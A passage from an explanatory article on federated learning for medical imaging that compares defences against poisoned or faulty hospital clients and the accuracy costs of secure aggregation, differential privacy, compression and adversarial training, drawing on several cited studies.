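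Faults may be a stronger reason than attacks to accept a loss of clean accuracy, since they can happen without anyone intending harm. *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) tested malfunctioning clients on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides. With one client malfunctioning at random, plain averaging had an accuracy of 50.4%, about what guessing between two classes would achieve. Krum reached 80.2%, and LIGHTYEAR, the method the paper proposes, reached 96.3%. Another defence, AFA, averaged 57.5% with a standard deviation of 18.3 points, so it probably worked in some runs and failed in others. A consortium that trains its model once needs to know how often a defence fails, because it will get the result of a single run rather than the average of many.

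Expected harm is also the same for a 1% chance of missing 1,000 cancers as for missing ten for certain. Hospitals may reasonably accept slightly higher expected harm to avoid the worse outcome. They could make this choice explicit by also setting a limit on worst-case harm.

### Encryption can remove the best options

Privacy rules may exclude a defence before any comparison begins. If the consortium in the example had to use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, it could not use the filter or the median. It could still use heavy noise, because the server can add noise to the average without reading individual updates. The filter dominated heavy noise on the original list, but the only alternative to heavy noise is now no defence, which has far worse results under attack. The consortium should therefore apply legal and privacy constraints before it removes dominated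 options. Otherwise, it might discard the best option it is allowed to use. It could also add defences that work with encryption to the list, such as FedGT or the geometric median of Pillutla and colleagues.

In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of secure aggregation and the median separately. Their model translates magnetic resonance images of the brain into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. It doesn't classify images, so the results don't measure missed diagnoses. Four centres trained the model, and a fifth provided an external test.

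Raggio and colleagues first tested privacy with a membership inference attack, in which the server tries to determine whether a given patient's scans were in a centre's training data. Without encryption, the attack had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. With secure aggregation, it fell to between 0.23 and 0.56, and the quality of the synthetic scans hardly changed. They call the lower values near-random, which is fair for three centres. At the fourth, the AUROC of 0.23 is well below 0.5, so an attacker who reversed every guess would get 0.77. The 0.23 may be a chance result from a small dataset.

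The poisoning test replaced one centre's training images with noise. The table shows the mean error of the synthetic scans, in Hounsfield units, when centre D was poisoned. The Hounsfield scale is the standard scale for CT brightness, on which air is −1,000 and water is 0.

| Aggregation | Centre A | Centre B | Centre C | External centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no poisoning | 87.0 | 118.8 | 95.0 | 107.1 |
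| Median, no poisoning | 89.2 | 108.6 | 98.1 | 108.6 |
| Average, poisoned | 764.9 | 790.0 | 740.3 | 787.0 |
| Median, poisoned | 85.0 | 122.5 | 126.6 | 130.6 |

The median raised error little or not at all when no images were poisoned, and it prevented the collapse that occurred with averaging. Under poisoning, the error at centre C was still almost 30 units higher than without it, a difference Raggio and colleagues consider potentially important for patients. The median's advantage was less consistent when the poisoned images contained only 10% noise. When centre A's images were poisoned at that level, the error at centre D was 70.5 units with averaging and 75.6 with the median. Disturbances this small may look like ordinary differences between scanners.

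Raggio and colleagues describe secure aggregation and the median as complementary, since the first protects privacy and the second protects the model. They did not test the two together, and the standard versions are incompatible, so a consortium cannot get both benefits simply by switching both on.

### What privacy noise costs

Differential privacy limits how much a model or an update can reveal about any one patient. Let $M$ be a randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one image. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

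$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, one image can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7. With $\varepsilon = 6$, the limit is about 400, a much weaker guarantee. To provide such a guarantee, a hospital usually limits the length of each image's gradient and adds random noise to the gradients during training.

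Differential privacy reduces accuracy much more in some networks than in others. Ziegler, Pfitzner and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, trained two networks to detect abnormal chest X-rays across 36 simulated clients. At $\varepsilon = 6$, DenseNet121 had an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.935 without noise, while ResNet50's fell from 0.938 to 0.764. A consortium that tested only one of these networks would conclude either that differential privacy does not reduce accuracy or that it reduces accuracy too much to be acceptable.

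DenseNet121 also lost accuracy in ways that did not show in its overall mean. At the clients with the most adult X-rays, AUROC fell by an average of 0.03 at $\varepsilon = 6$ and 0.06 at $\varepsilon = 3$. Most of the other clients had very few images, so chance could easily have raised their scores enough to offset the loss. Privacy noise therefore needs the same hospital-by-hospital check as any other defence.

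Combining privacy with robustness can cost more than the two do separately. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved a lower limit on the training error when hospitals do not trust the server to keep their updates private. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit is of the order

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 K N^2} + \frac{f}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 N^2} + \frac{f}{K}\,\zeta^2$$

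for $K$ hospitals with $N$ images each, $f$ attackers, $d$ parameters and differences of size $\zeta$ between the hospitals' gradients. The first term is the cost of privacy and the last is the cost of robustness. The middle term is an extra cost that appears only when the consortium wants both. More images shrink the first two terms but not the last one.

The middle term is $f/d$ times the first, so it is negligible for one attacker and a model with 10,000 parameters. Allouah and colleagues obtain this bound with a new rule that averages the $K-f$ updates that vary least along their most variable direction. The best available error bound for the ordinary and geometric medians has an extra factor of $d$ in the middle term, so with one attacker the added error could be about as large as the error from privacy alone. The choice of robust rule therefore matters more when the updates contain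 privacy noise.

The proof of the lower limit assumes very strong privacy. For six hospitals with 3,000 images each, it requires $\varepsilon$ below about 0.03, whereas Ziegler and colleagues used values from 1 to 10, so the theorem does not directly apply to settings like theirs. Allouah and colleagues also cite work showing that privacy and robustness can help each other if the hospitals trust the server with their updates.

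*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars et al., 2026) examines a different part of the error, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Under attack, adding noise widens this gap when privacy is weak but narrows it when privacy is strong. The effect reverses at the point where attackers can no longer tell whether a particular record was in the training data. However, a narrow gap does not make a model good, because a model that has learned nothing performs equally badly on training data and new data.

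Privacy noise can also hide malicious updates from existing filters. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in tests on non-medical images and text, and the countermeasures they tried reduced accuracy or privacy. A filter's results without privacy noise therefore don't reliably predict its performance once noise is added.

A consortium has to test protections separately and together to find out which one causes a loss in performance. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* uses a suitable starting design. It tests plain averaging, averaging with privacy noise, a trimmed mean, and a trimmed mean with privacy noise under attack, and includes plain averaging without an attack as a reference. Adding attack-free runs of the three protected systems would show how much each protection reduces performance in normal use, and would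 bring the full comparison to eight runs per seed.

### Privacy, compression and adversarial training together

In *Can collaborative learning be private, robust and scalable?*, a group led from the Technical University of Munich (Usynin, Klause and colleagues, 2022) combined differential privacy, adversarial training and compression in one framework. The compression stores each parameter as an 8-bit whole number instead of a 32-bit decimal. The group tested the framework on small colour photographs and on chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. The tests used two clients, one of them hostile, and a server that used plain averaging.

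Compression reduced the size of the two networks by 74.4% and 76.6%, while accuracy stayed within 1% of its original value. It also improved accuracy under evasion attacks by up to 20% in some cases, but only when the attacker had prepared the altered images on a different model. It made no significant difference against an attacker who had the model itself, as a member hospital would.

Adversarial training improved robustness in every setting but reduced overall accuracy by up to 13%. The loss was much smaller when adversarial training was combined with differential privacy. Training on images generated by projected gradient descent took up to eight times as long as training on images from the single-step method. Using altered images for 20% of the training data usually gave the best robustness.

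Differential privacy protected against attacks during training but could make evasion after training easier. It limits the influence of unusual examples, so it greatly reduced the damage from altered training images, even when the attacker controlled 40% of the training data. However, in some cases, altered images prepared on one private model fooled another private model with the same architecture almost every time. When the attacker prepared the images on a model without privacy noise, the private model kept 30% accuracy, compared with 5% for the ordinary model.

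A consortium worried only about poisoning could reasonably choose differential privacy based on these results, but one worried about evasion would need to examine them more closely. A weighted average of the results for the two attacks would hide this difference. The framework also does not settle the whole choice, because the experiments include no robust aggregation rule and use only two clients, one of them an attacker, which leaves no honest majority. Usynin and colleagues report accuracy but not how many children with pneumonia each combination missed, so a hospital would have to rerun the tests to apply a minimum safety standard.
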